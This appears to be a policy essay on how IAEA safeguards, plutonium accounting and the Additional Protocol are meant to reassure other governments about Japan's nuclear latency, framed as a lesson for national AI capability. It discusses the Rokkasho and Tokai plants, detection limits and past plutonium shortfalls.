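# Safeguards and transparency as reassurance about Japan's nuclear latency, and their lessons for national AI capability

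## What Japan could build and what other governments want to know

Japan had 15 operating nuclear power reactors at the end of March 2026, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *White Paper on Nuclear Energy 2025* (2026). It also has a uranium enrichment plant, an unfinished plant for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and no nuclear weapons. It signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 1970 and ratified it in 1976, promising never to acquire nuclear weapons, and its Atomic Energy Basic Act limits nuclear work to peaceful purposes. But its plants, plutonium and engineers could all serve a weapons programme. Specialists use the term nuclear latency for this ability to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly without having built any.

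Other governments have to decide how much Japan's nuclear capability should worry them. Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), published accounts of Japan's plutonium, political pledges and American rights over some uses of nuclear fuel help them decide. These measures are meant to reassure other governments by lowering their estimates of how likely Japan is to turn its capability against them. American allies that gather the chips, electricity and skilled people to build very strong AI systems at short notice may one day need similar measures, and they could learn from Japan's several decades of experience.

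### From used fuel to MOX fuel

An ordinary power reactor burns uranium. Some of the uranium absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, so the used fuel contains leftover uranium, a little under one per cent plutonium, and intensely radioactive waste. A country can bury this fuel as it is, which engineers call an open fuel cycle. Japan has chosen a closed fuel cycle, in which it recovers the uranium and plutonium to make new fuel.

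Recovery begins with reprocessing, in which operators dissolve the used fuel and chemically separate the plutonium and uranium from the waste, which they later melt into glass for burial. The plutonium leaves this stage as a nitrate solution, which the operators convert, together with uranium, into a mixed-oxide powder. A second factory turns the powder into assemblies of mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, which a reactor can burn much as it burns uranium fuel.

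The Japan Atomic Energy Commission defends the policy of reprocessing used fuel on grounds of energy supply and waste. Japan buys most of its uranium services abroad, and the commission estimates that 1,000 kg of used fuel can yield about 100 kg of MOX fuel and 130 kg of fuel from recovered uranium. It also expects reprocessing to cut the volume of high-level waste to about a quarter, and it estimates that reprocessing and MOX fabrication make up about 5% of the total cost of nuclear power.

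Other governments worry about the middle of this sequence. Plutonium inside used fuel is hard to steal or divert because the radiation would kill anyone who handled the fuel without heavy shielding, and extracting the plutonium takes a chemical plant. Reprocessing removes these barriers, and no version of it for civil use avoids this. Afterward, the plutonium counts as separated until a reactor has irradiated it again, and a government that wanted it for weapons would already have completed the hardest industrial step.

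Japan has two reprocessing plants. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Inventory and Inventory changes of Nuclear Material in Japan* lists the older one, at Tokai, as under decommissioning and the much larger one, at Rokkasho in the far north of the main island, as under construction. Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, the operator, broke ground at Rokkasho in 1993 and planned to finish in 1997. It has since postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). Equipment failures caused the early delays, and stricter safety rules after the 2011 Fukushima accident caused many of the later ones. The current deadline is the end of March 2027.

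The governor of Aomori, the prefecture where the plant stands, told reporters that the plant's completion would "definitely be delayed" again. Kansai Electric Power held to the deadline in its June progress report to Fukui prefecture, *使用済燃料対策ロードマップの進捗状況に関する福井県へのご報告* (2026), explaining that the operator would save time by running several remaining jobs in parallel. In September the operator had still not finished its amended design application. At a meeting on 7 September, the regulator's reviewers told it to keep preparing that document and to settle how it would carry out a trial run and the remaining inspections, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's note of the meeting, *日本原燃株式会社 設工認申請の対応状況に係る審議結果* (2026). Completion has already been postponed 27 times, so the governor seems more likely to be right.

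MOX fabrication is in a similar state. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency, a state research body, has a plutonium fuel facility at Tokai, but it moved no plutonium into fabrication in 2025. A commercial MOX plant is under construction beside the Rokkasho reprocessing plant and will use its plutonium. JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's forum, gives fiscal 2027 as the completion target. For now, Japan's power reactors get their MOX fuel from France.

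If the plants open, they will handle large quantities of plutonium. Under the operator's January 2026 plan, summarised in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), the reprocessing plant would extract its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium in the second half of fiscal 2027 and reach 3.2 tonnes a year in fiscal 2030. The MOX plant would produce its first fuel in fiscal 2030, containing 2.0 tonnes of plutonium, so separation would exceed use by more than a tonne that year. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again* (Takubo and von Hippel, 2023) cites the utilities' figure of 6.6 tonnes a year for plutonium separation at full design capacity.

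### How much plutonium, and how good for weapons

The IAEA measures nuclear material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is the amount from which a state could make one bomb, allowing for losses during production. For plutonium, that is 8 kg, about what a tonne of used fuel at Rokkasho would yield.

The Cabinet Office's annual *Status Report on Plutonium Management in Japan* (2026) lists 9.9 tonnes of separated plutonium in Japan at the end of 2025 and another 34.5 tonnes that Japanese utilities own in Britain and France. The right-hand column below shows these amounts divided by 8 kg.

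| Where | In what form | Tonnes | Significant quantities (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants in Japan | Mostly MOX powder | 3.8 | 470 |
| Fuel fabrication facility at Tokai | MOX powder, finished fuel | 3.9 | 490 |
| Reactors and research sites in Japan | Fresh fuel, research material | 2.2 | 280 |
| **Total in Japan** | | **9.9** | **1,240** |
| Britain | Awaiting fabrication into fuel | 21.7 | 2,710 |
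| France | Awaiting fabrication into fuel | 12.8 | 1,600 |
| **Total worldwide** | | **44.4** | **5,550** |

Critics usually quote the larger total. EurAsian Times (2026), covering Chinese military commentary on Japan's defence industry, described the 44.4 tonnes as enough for thousands of warheads. The arithmetic is correct, but Japan could not quickly seize the plutonium held in France and Britain, so the smaller total is a better guide to what it could do quickly. Even that is a very large amount for a country without nuclear weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's *Aiming for reduction in plutonium stocks and adoption of new international norms* (2019), by a working group of former diplomats and nuclear officials, notes that Japan owned 95% of all separated plutonium held by non-nuclear-weapon states at the end of 2016, when its stock at home and abroad was 47 tonnes. The paper assumes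 6 kg per bomb, the amount in the Nagasaki weapon, which would raise every figure in the last column by a third.

All these conversions assume that the plutonium would work in a weapon, which some nuclear energy experts deny. Plutonium comes in several isotopes, atoms of the same element with different weights. Only some of them, chiefly plutonium-239 and plutonium-241, split readily in a chain reaction, and they make up about 67% of the stock in Japan. Nuclear-armed states have preferred material with a far higher share of plutonium-239. The sceptics conclude that it would be impractical to make weapons from "reactor-grade" plutonium, the kind that comes from power stations. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's group rejected that view and agreed with the IAEA that a state could use reactor-grade plutonium in a bomb and that the material therefore needs strict control. The United States disclosed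 in 1977 that it had set off a device made with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962. The test did not fully settle the question, because the term covered a wider range of material in 1962 than it does now and the US government has never published the exact mix.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are making different claims. "Impractical" is a judgement about what a government with time and money would choose, and a government planning a large and dependable arsenal might well prefer to produce purer material. The IAEA's position is about what a government could do with the material it already has. A neighbour worried about a sudden decision in a crisis has to plan for that possibility, and so do inspectors, whose 8 kg threshold also covers reactor-grade plutonium.

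### Latency, hedging and breakout time

Latency describes a country's capabilities, not its motives. John Carlson, a former head of Australia's safeguards office, defines it as a peaceful programme's possession of dual-use capabilities that could produce nuclear weapons. *Japan's nuclear latency* (Albessard 2022), a study for a French military research institute, adds that researchers count money, industry and trained engineers along with fissile material, and that in Japan's case they also consider the space programme, because a country that can launch satellites knows a good deal about missiles. All of these capabilities are legal under the NPT.

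A state hedges when it deliberately keeps its latency as an option for worse times. Writers on Japan most often use the political scientist Ariel Levite's definition, which includes states that merely appear to keep such an option open. Levite called Japan the most salient example to date. Other scholars cite an internal 1969 foreign ministry study recommending that Japan maintain the capability to build nuclear weapons.

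There is also a strong case that Japan is not deliberately hedging. *Dynamic institutionalization*, an article on the origins of Japan's nuclear policies, attributes the plutonium programme to domestic politics and to having nowhere to put used fuel permanently. On this account, Japan reprocesses because it cannot easily stop, and it has a separate reason for forgoing the bomb, which is that it trusts extended deterrence, the American promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons if necessary. Three decades of delay at Rokkasho are consistent with a programme that continues through inertia, but they do not refute hedging, since a hedger with 9.9 tonnes of plutonium in store has no urgent need for more.

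Albessard examines how the ambiguity works in practice, leaving aside the question of original intent. He argues that Tokyo cultivates it for leverage, because the unspoken possibility of a Japanese bomb discourages China and North Korea from pressing too hard and gives Washington a reason to keep renewing its guarantee. If he is right, Japan will never want to reassure other governments completely, since that would give up the leverage. Its safeguards and transparency measures may therefore fall short partly by choice, which makes them harder to judge.

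Breakout time is the time from deciding to use a latent capability to having the finished product. Analysts who developed the idea for Iran use a narrower measure, the time a state would need to produce the material for one device. For Japan that time is near zero, because the separated plutonium already exists, so estimates for Japan have to cover the work of turning it into a weapon. Albessard reports that these estimates have often fallen between six months and a year. An internal government paper that the newspaper Sankei Shimbun disclosed in 2006 estimated three to five years for a prototype warhead.

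Estimates of how long Japan would need to build a nuclear weapon differ tenfold, which is reason to be wary of quoting a single number. They depend heavily on their assumptions. Analysts who accept reactor-grade plutonium can start from the existing stock, while those who reject it have to add the years needed to make purer material. One crude device would take less time than a tested warhead on a missile. A purely technical estimate also leaves out the months or years that a divided cabinet, a hostile public and reluctant engineers might add. The practical use of an estimate for a foreign government is to judge whether it would notice a Japanese decision early enough to do something about it.

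### What a watcher asks, and what could answer

A government watching Japan may have several worries that are easy to confuse. One is that someone is now taking plutonium out of the declared plants. Measurement and inspection can address this, but they have to be precise, because one significant quantity is less than a tenth of one per cent of the separated plutonium in the country. Another is that Japan has a hidden programme, at sites or with material that it never declared. Counting the declared stock more carefully would not reveal such a programme, so inspectors have to look for traces of activity elsewhere. The IAEA gave Japan a clean result on both points for 2025.

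Finally, other governments may want to know whether a future Japanese government will decide to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors cannot settle this, because there is nothing yet to find, and a country that had sincerely complied for fifty years could still change its mind. The answer depends on the strength of Japan's domestic restraints, on how threatening China and North Korea become, and above all on whether Tokyo continues to believe that the United States will protect it.

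An action by Japan reveals something about its intentions only if a state with bad intentions would be less likely to take it. Economists and students of international relations call such an action a costly signal when the reason is that it would hurt a dishonest state much more than an honest one. Opening a plant to inspectors is a modest expense and inconvenience for an honest government, but it may expose everything a cheating government is hiding. Surrendering material is another example. In 2014 Japan and the United States agreed that Japan would hand over 331 kg of plutonium from a research facility, about 41 significant quantities. A government planning a bomb would have been reluctant to give that up, though less so if it still had tonnes more, as Japan did.

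An invented example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a country has a secret weapons programme, and inspectors then visit and find nothing wrong. Suppose also that a country with a secret programme would pass such an inspection half the time, while a country without one would pass 98% of the time and set off a false alarm the other 2%.

Of 1,000 hypothetical countries that look like this one, 200 have a secret programme, and 100 of those pass. Of the 800 innocent countries, 784 pass. So 100 of the 884 countries that pass are cheating, and a clean result lowers the watcher's estimate of the chance of cheating from 20% to about 11%.

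Now suppose the country instead pledges never to build nuclear weapons. Every innocent country would make this pledge, and so would 95% of the cheats, because it is easy to make and silence would look suspicious. Of the 1,000 countries, 800 innocent ones and 190 cheats make the pledge, so the estimated chance that the country is a cheat falls only from 20% to 190 in 990, or about 19%.

The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

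odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance that a cheat produces it ÷ chance that an innocent state does)

The starting odds are 1 to 4. The inspection multiplies them by 0.51 and the pledge by 0.95. A multiplier of 1 would mean the watcher had learned nothing. The inspection is persuasive because the inspectors could have reported a problem, which would have raised the estimate to about 86%.

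A second clean inspection would lower the estimate to about 6%, but only if each inspection had an independent chance of detecting cheating. Repeating inspections would not make them more likely to detect a programme at a site that inspectors never visit.

The example also shows why inspections do so little to ease worries about the future. A watcher who accepts that nothing is hidden may still wonder whether the country is hedging. A hedger has no secret programme for inspectors to find, so it passes 98% of the time, as often as a country that has given up the idea of weapons for good. The multiplier is therefore 1, and a pass doesn't change the watcher's estimate. To change it, Japan would have to do something a hedger would be very reluctant to do, such as running down its stock of separated plutonium or giving a foreign government real control over its fuel.

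## How inspectors check Japan's declared nuclear material

The basic job of inspectors in Japan is to confirm that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA calls secret removal of this material "diversion." A government could divert a bomb's worth of plutonium all at once or a little every week for a year, and the gradual method would be harder to detect.

Under the NPT, a country without nuclear weapons must let the IAEA check all of its nuclear material, an arrangement called comprehensive, or full-scope, safeguards. Japan had let the IAEA check particular supplies since 1959, when it concluded the world's first safeguards agreement, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's *Comprehensive Summary of Safeguards in Japan* (2019). Under its comprehensive agreement (INFCIRC/255), which took effect on 2 December 1977, Japan declares its nuclear material and inspectors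 check whether the declaration is true.

### From design drawings to a yearly balance

The IAEA expects a government to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one. The government must then supply the plant's layout, the route nuclear material will take through it and the accounting procedures, as early as possible before any material arrives. Inspectors compare this information with the actual building, because an undeclared pipe could let plutonium bypass the points where they measure it.

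*Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes how large a job this was at Rokkasho. Michael Ehinger worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and Shirley Johnson had headed the IAEA's safeguards project for the plant. The IAEA picked just under 100 of the plant's hundreds of vessels as important for safeguards and took part in calibrating them, so that it could trust the gauges' later volume readings. For the most important vessels, inspectors watched three full calibration runs. They also used a laser rangefinder to make a digital record of the pipework, so that they could spot later changes. Tests before start-up exposed a design flaw in the tank where the plant first measures dissolved fuel. Air bubbles collected under metal sheaths and distorted the pressure readings, and the operator had to cut the sheaths away.

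The IAEA also divides each plant into material balance areas, where the operator can measure everything that enters or leaves and take stock of what is inside. In a reprocessing plant, one area runs from the arrival of used fuel to the tank where the operator first measures the dissolved plutonium, and the next covers the chemical separation. Until the plutonium reaches that tank, the only figure is the power company's calculation of how much the fuel should contain, based on its history in the reactor. Accountants call the gap between this calculation and the first measurement a shipper/receiver difference.

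Operators report each receipt and shipment, list their stock after each stocktaking and submit a balance for the period. The Nuclear Material Control Center, a foundation that does much of the government's safeguards work, checks these reports against earlier ones and those of other plants. The government then sends the reports to the IAEA through the foreign ministry.

Stocktaking normally happens once a year. The operator clears as much material as possible out of the equipment, then counts and measures everything, which takes about a week at a large plant. Inspectors audit the books, count items and check their identity numbers. They measure the radiation from closed containers, which is quick, and send samples for chemical analysis, which is slower but more precise.

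Between visits, inspectors rely on seals and cameras. A broken seal is evidence that someone has opened a container, and a camera may record anyone moving it. If the seal is intact and the pictures show nothing unusual, inspectors do not need to measure the contents again. Seals and cameras work best for items inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies and sealed cans.

At the end of the period, the accountants compare the books with the measured stock:

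material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 560 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg. The missing plutonium may be stuck in the pipes or sitting in badly measured waste, or it may never have existed because an instrument read too high. Someone may also have taken it. Inspectors must judge whether 40 kg is more than ordinary errors could explain. They also compare the operator's measurements with their own, since a dishonest operator could falsify the figures to make the books balance.

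### Japanese inspectors and the laboratory at Rokkasho

Japan has its own safeguards inspectors, who work alongside the IAEA's and largely repeat their checks. The Japan Safeguards Office, part of the Nuclear Regulation Authority, is in charge but delegates most inspections to the Nuclear Material Control Center, which has conducted them since January 2000.

Japanese inspectors spent 1,954 person-days on inspections in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority. Control center staff worked 1,810 of these and government inspectors the other 144. Three reprocessing facilities took up 717 person-days, more than a third of the total, although Tokai is being decommissioned and Rokkasho is unfinished. The country's 58 power reactors, including those that no longer operate, took up only 183. The inspectors evidently concentrate on places that hold separated plutonium or could produce it.

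Licence holders filed 4,958 accounting reports in the same year, but only 1,208 were full reports on changes in stock, physical inventories and material balances. The rest were twice-yearly returns from users of very small quantities, such as laboratories that stain electron microscope samples with uranium.

None of these figures measures the IAEA's own effort. The IAEA describes its work to member governments in an annual Safeguards Implementation Report, but publishes only part of it. Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority lists 89 verifications of plant design that the IAEA carried out with Japanese officials in 2025. In 2019, the Authority said Japan received more IAEA checks in the field than any other country. When the Tokai reprocessing plant was running, the IAEA kept one inspector there on each of three daily shifts and sent more for the monthly stock checks.

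Japanese and IAEA inspections reassure different people. Japanese inspectors improve the country's records and make it harder for a plant worker to steal plutonium. But a foreign government that suspects the Japanese state will give their findings much less weight, and will want to know what the IAEA could establish independently.

The two inspectorates work most closely together at Rokkasho, where they have shared an on-site laboratory since 2005. The plant's automatic system draws most samples and sends them to the laboratory through pneumatic tubes. The IAEA added equipment to confirm that each sample comes from the right vessel and that nobody has tampered with the vial. Analysts on site get results sooner and can work with larger samples than the dried specimens the IAEA would otherwise ship to its laboratory near Vienna.

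Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014) object in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* that the IAEA shares this laboratory with the plant's operator, which could allow tampering. The IAEA actually shares it with the Japanese inspectorate, although the samples do pass through the operator's equipment. The objection still matters because the state itself would be the suspect in a diversion. Ehinger and Johnson wanted assurance that the state could not use its knowledge of shared equipment to help an operator mislead the IAEA, and they recommended separate instruments for each party wherever possible.

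### The limit at plants that handle plutonium in bulk

Inspectors cannot count plutonium that moves through a plant as a liquid or a powder, so they must measure it, and every measurement contains some error.

At full capacity, Rokkasho would process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. (The utilities' lower estimate of 6.6 tonnes would reduce the thresholds below by about a sixth.) The IAEA has long expected a measurement error of about 1% in a reprocessing plant's material balance. For 8 tonnes, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

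If 80 kg is the standard deviation, a measure of the typical size of the error, a plant from which nothing had been diverted would still show a gap or surplus larger than that in about one year out of three. Inspectors therefore have to decide how large a gap should trigger an alarm. An expert group that advises the IAEA recommended detecting 90–95% of diversions while keeping false alarms below 5%. Holding false alarms to 5% requires an alarm level of 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg.

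A real loss of 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations above the alarm level:

loss detected 95% of the time = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg = about 263 kg

The same method gives the chance of an alarm for smaller losses.

| Plutonium missing over a year | Significant quantities (about) | Chance of an alarm |
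|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5% |
| 8 kg | 1 | 6% |
| 80 kg | 10 | 26% |
| 132 kg | 16 | 50% |
| 263 kg | 33 | 95% |

An annual balance alone is almost useless for detecting the loss of 8 kg of material, one bomb's worth. A plant that had lost that much would pass 94% of the time, and a plant that had lost nothing would pass 95% of the time. A pass would therefore multiply the odds an observer assigns to such a diversion by 0.99, compared with 0.51 for the hypothetical inspection discussed earlier.

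Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made this criticism in 1990. His estimate for Rokkasho was 246 kg, which implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes a year. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, revisited Miller's argument in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005) and found that the IAEA's expected error had not improved since. He also pointed out that the IAEA had once used a looser goal, based on what instruments could detect, and had since dropped it. He thought this might conceal how poorly conventional accounting performed.

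Lyman also argued that people had grown more tolerant of false alarms after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so inspectors could set more sensitive alarms. This would help them detect losses of many tens of kilograms, but not a single bomb's worth. If inspectors accepted false alarms 20% of the time, their chance of an alarm after an 8 kg loss would rise only to 23%. To detect a loss that small reliably, they need smaller measurement errors or different evidence.

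### What frequent balances, sensors and cameras add

One way to reduce the error is to balance the plutonium accounts more often. If plutonium flowed through Rokkasho evenly, about 670 kg would pass through in a month. An error of 1% would then be 6.7 kg, and inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 22 kg. Over ten days, the loss they could detect with the same probability would fall to about 7 kg, just under one significant quantity. These are best cases, since they leave out the error in measuring the plutonium inside the plant at the beginning and end of each period. That error does not shrink when the period gets shorter.

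The operator cannot stop and empty a large plant every ten days, so in near-real-time accountancy it estimates how much plutonium the running plant contains. Rokkasho's operator built scale models of the separation columns and of an evaporator to learn how to estimate their contents. But its sampling system cannot draw from many vessels at once, so the IAEA chose smaller checks about three times a month, timed for when most of the plutonium is in tanks that inspectors can verify.

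Frequent balances are better at catching a sudden loss than a slow one. Someone who removed 8 kg of plutonium over a year would take about 0.2 kg in each ten-day period, far too little to notice. Inspectors can add the periods together, which partly cancels out random errors. But if an instrument always reads slightly high, its errors build up from period to period along with any missing plutonium.

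An accident at Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant is a reason for caution about such systems. In 2001 the operator and European inspectors described near-real-time accountancy there as fully operational. According to Lyman, a pipe later leaked dissolved fuel containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium, and nobody noticed for eight months. The accountancy department did see the first sign of the leak, though, before any safety instrument detected it.

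Rokkasho's designers added other kinds of evidence. Ehinger and Johnson count more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 camera systems at the plant. Instruments in the tanks record the movement of liquids, so inspectors can look for transfers that do not fit the declared operations. Cameras and radiation detectors at the storage ponds show whether used fuel is coming in or going out. Detectors on the waste routes pick up neutrons from curium, which accompanies plutonium in used fuel, and analysts use these measurements to estimate how much plutonium the waste contains. Inspectors also visit at short notice to see whether the plant is operating as declared.

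With this equipment, inspectors can detect an unexpected transfer or an opened container without having to find a difference of 8 kg between two totals of 8,000 kg.

The people who designed the system give essentially this reply to Miller and Lyman. Ehinger and Johnson write that the IAEA's measurements were always known to be too insensitive to detect the loss of one significant quantity at a plant of this size, so the IAEA developed a programme of extra measures to give assurance that the plant was operating as declared. Johnson (2009), in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, calculated the same 80 kg error and gave it as the reason for requiring additional measures.

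The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about how much the extra measures are worth. Kuperman and colleagues call cameras and seals useful but no substitute for better accounting, because inspectors cannot use them in many parts of a plant full of pipes, valves and pumps. They also report a 6% error for one of Rokkasho's systems for monitoring plutonium solutions. In 2014 they wrote that the measures Johnson wanted were not yet in place. The Nuclear Regulation Authority's 2019 account describes short-notice checks at the plant, so that part of the criticism may be out of date.

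Neither Ehinger and Johnson nor their critics estimate the chance that the whole system would detect the loss of 8 kg. That chance is probably far higher than 6%, because a diverter would have to deceive several systems at once and keep their records consistent. But outsiders cannot check this as they can check the accounting calculation, so they have to trust the IAEA's judgement.

The problem is also less pressing while Rokkasho is not operating, because inspectors are mostly watching material in storage, where seals, cameras and item counts work well. Their clean results for recent years are therefore weak evidence that they could track 8 tonnes a year moving through the plant.

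### Detection time and conversion time

An alarm is most useful to other governments if it comes while they can still act. The IAEA therefore estimates the "conversion time", which is how long a state would need to turn different materials into finished metal parts for a bomb.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Traditional detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 7–10 days | One month |
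| Plutonium oxide, plutonium nitrate or unirradiated MOX | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |

Inspectors could meet the one-month goal for detecting a diversion of separated plutonium and still raise the alarm after the weapon parts were finished. The checks every ten days at Rokkasho would give earlier warning if the loss was large enough to detect and the IAEA acted on it quickly.

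The IAEA's conversion times rest on the very pessimistic assumption that a state has already built the necessary workshops, practised with substitute materials, and made and tested all the non-nuclear parts. They also leave out the time needed to move the plutonium and assemble the weapon. The breakout estimates for Japan are much longer because they include much of the preparation that the IAEA assumes is already finished.

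A month's delay would matter little if Japan still had years of weapons work ahead, but could matter a great deal if it had secretly done that work in advance. The IAEA searches separately for undeclared activity to find out which is true, and where it has found nothing, it may relax its timeliness goals for declared material. Lyman objects to relying so heavily on this search at the expense of basic accounting.

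A Japanese government that had decided to build weapons might also not need secrecy, since it could openly seize the separated plutonium in its stores. Inspectors could not prevent this, but they would almost certainly notice broken seals, blocked cameras or a refusal to let them in. Other governments could then respond in whatever remained of Japan's breakout time. For a country with so much separated plutonium at home, this warning may be more valuable than the ability to detect the loss of a single significant quantity.

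### Two shortfalls at Tokai

Inspectors have faced several serious accounting problems at Tokai, including two large shortfalls. One involved plutonium stuck inside a fuel plant, and the other was mostly plutonium that had gone into waste at the reprocessing plant next door. Kuperman and colleagues also describe a stock of fuel scrap at the site that reportedly held 100–150 kg of plutonium, much of it too impure to measure accurately from outside. In 1998 the IAEA announced that the operator would spend five years making the scrap uniform enough for better checks.

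The fuel plant opened in 1988. Workers handled plutonium powder in glove boxes, sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls, and powder stuck to the equipment. The operator and the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States developed a way to measure this residue from outside the boxes, but with an uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994, about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for, and 15% of that is more than 10 kg. The IAEA therefore could not rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb, even if nearly all of the 69 kg was in the boxes.

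The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the boxes open, recover the powder and analyse it chemically. The operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public in 1994. Nuclear Monitor's *PU no longer unaccounted for?* (1994) reported that Japanese officials confirmed on 10 May that year that about 70 kg had built up as dust in 17 glove boxes. A spokesman for the operator said, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line."

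The operator then shut the plant, recovered the plutonium and replaced old glove boxes, at a cost of $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that it had cut the gap to less than 10 kg. Kuperman and colleagues note that this was still not below one significant quantity. The work supported the innocent explanation, since most of the missing plutonium turned up where the operator had said it was. But it took more than two years after the disclosure, while the IAEA aims to detect the loss of this type of material within a month.

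The second case became public in January 2003, when the government reported that the Tokai reprocessing plant had since 1977 extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected (The Japan Times, *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short*, 2003). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that enough plutonium for 25 bombs was unaccounted for.

The discrepancy was a shipper/receiver difference. Power companies had estimated by calculation how much plutonium their used fuel contained, and the plant measured less after dissolving it. Much of the confusion came from comparing these two figures. The gap still mattered to inspectors, because someone could in principle have removed material before it reached the measuring tank.

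In April 2003 the science ministry reduced the figure to 59 kg after a joint investigation with the IAEA and the operator. The ministry's report to the Atomic Energy Commission accounts for the 206 kg as follows.

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Washed off filters into liquid waste, bypassing the measuring tank | 106 kg |
| Radioactive decay before measurement, which earlier accounts had left out | 29 kg |
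| Stuck to the chopped metal tubes that had held the fuel | 12 kg |
| Remaining difference | 59 kg |

The ministry considered the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9% of the plutonium the plant had processed, reasonable given measurement and calculation errors. The IAEA confirmed the revised figures. More than half of the original gap was real plutonium that had gone into waste without passing through the measuring tank, although The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) attributed the discrepancy to a computational error.

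Kuperman and colleagues reasonably doubt that the ministry could have arrived at such exact figures, because plutonium in liquid waste and on metal tubes is difficult to measure. Nobody has traced the remaining difference, about seven significant quantities, kilogram by kilogram. But IAEA evidence also supported the main explanation. The agency had arranged in 1996 to take random samples from the waste tanks, and the results showed that the operator's declarations were wrong, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*.

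The IAEA gave Japan those results in 1998, five years before the public heard about the shortfall. In 2003 the ministry admitted that the correction had taken too long and promised to respond faster.

Japan seems to have kept the IAEA's confidence after both cases. When the reprocessing shortfall became public, the IAEA said it remained confident that nobody had diverted nuclear material from the plant. In June 2004 it concluded for the first time that all of Japan's nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities, and in September it began to introduce a system that allowed fewer routine inspections at some sites. It has reached the same conclusion about Japan's nuclear material every year since, as Shimizu (2026) noted with satisfaction on Japan's behalf in *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*.

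The critics drew the opposite lesson. They argue that if a cooperative country with advanced equipment needed years to explain gaps amounting to many bombs' worth of plutonium, inspectors would struggle even more with a government trying to deceive them. They accept that Japan appeared to cooperate in good faith, and they do not accuse it of diverting plutonium. The IAEA could be patient at Tokai partly because it already trusted Japan, but a neighbour that does not trust Japan has less reason to accept an explanation that arrives years late.

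## The Additional Protocol and the search for undeclared activity

The shortfalls at Tokai came to light because the accounts showed how much plutonium should have been there. If a government never declares some of its nuclear material, the accounts can still balance, leaving inspectors no shortfall to investigate. In 1991 it emerged that Iraq, an NPT member with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, had run a nuclear weapons programme that the IAEA had missed. Some of the work had taken place at sites that inspectors visited, in buildings next to the ones they checked, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional*, a history from the US Brookhaven National Laboratory.

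Iraq's safeguards agreement covered all its nuclear material, but in practice it largely confined inspectors to agreed points in declared facilities and gave the IAEA little information about the rest of the country. In the history's second volume, Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010) describe two ways of addressing this weakness. The IAEA could interpret its existing agreements broadly, arguing that a duty to look for undeclared material implied the powers to do so, or governments could write new powers into a separate agreement. Most governments wanted the powers in writing. Their negotiators finished a model text in April 1997, the IAEA's governing board approved it in May, and each country could then decide whether to conclude its own Additional Protocol.

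### What Japan must declare and where inspectors may go

Japan's version is a *Protocol Additional* to its 1977 safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Besides reporting on nuclear material and the plants that hold it, Japan must now describe every building on each nuclear site, factories that make certain specialised equipment, such as parts for enrichment plants, and government-backed nuclear fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. It must also make "every reasonable effort" to report private research on enrichment and reprocessing. It reports exports of listed equipment every three months and confirms imports when the IAEA asks.

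Inspectors can then visit places that ordinary inspections would not reach. The IAEA calls these visits complementary access, and the rules for them depend on the place.

| Place | When the IAEA may go | What inspectors may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site, and declared places such as uranium mines | To check that nothing is undeclared, without any particular suspicion | Look around, measure radiation, take environmental samples |
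| Declared research centres and factories outside nuclear sites | To settle a question or an inconsistency | The same, and examine production and shipping records |
| Anywhere else in Japan | To settle a question or an inconsistency | Take environmental samples, and do more only if these leave the question open |

The IAEA must normally give 24 hours' written notice and state its reasons. If inspectors are already at a site for other work, two hours is enough. Japan can send officials with the inspectors and can ask for limits that protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still do what they came to do. If Japan cannot give access to a place outside the nuclear sites, it must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means.

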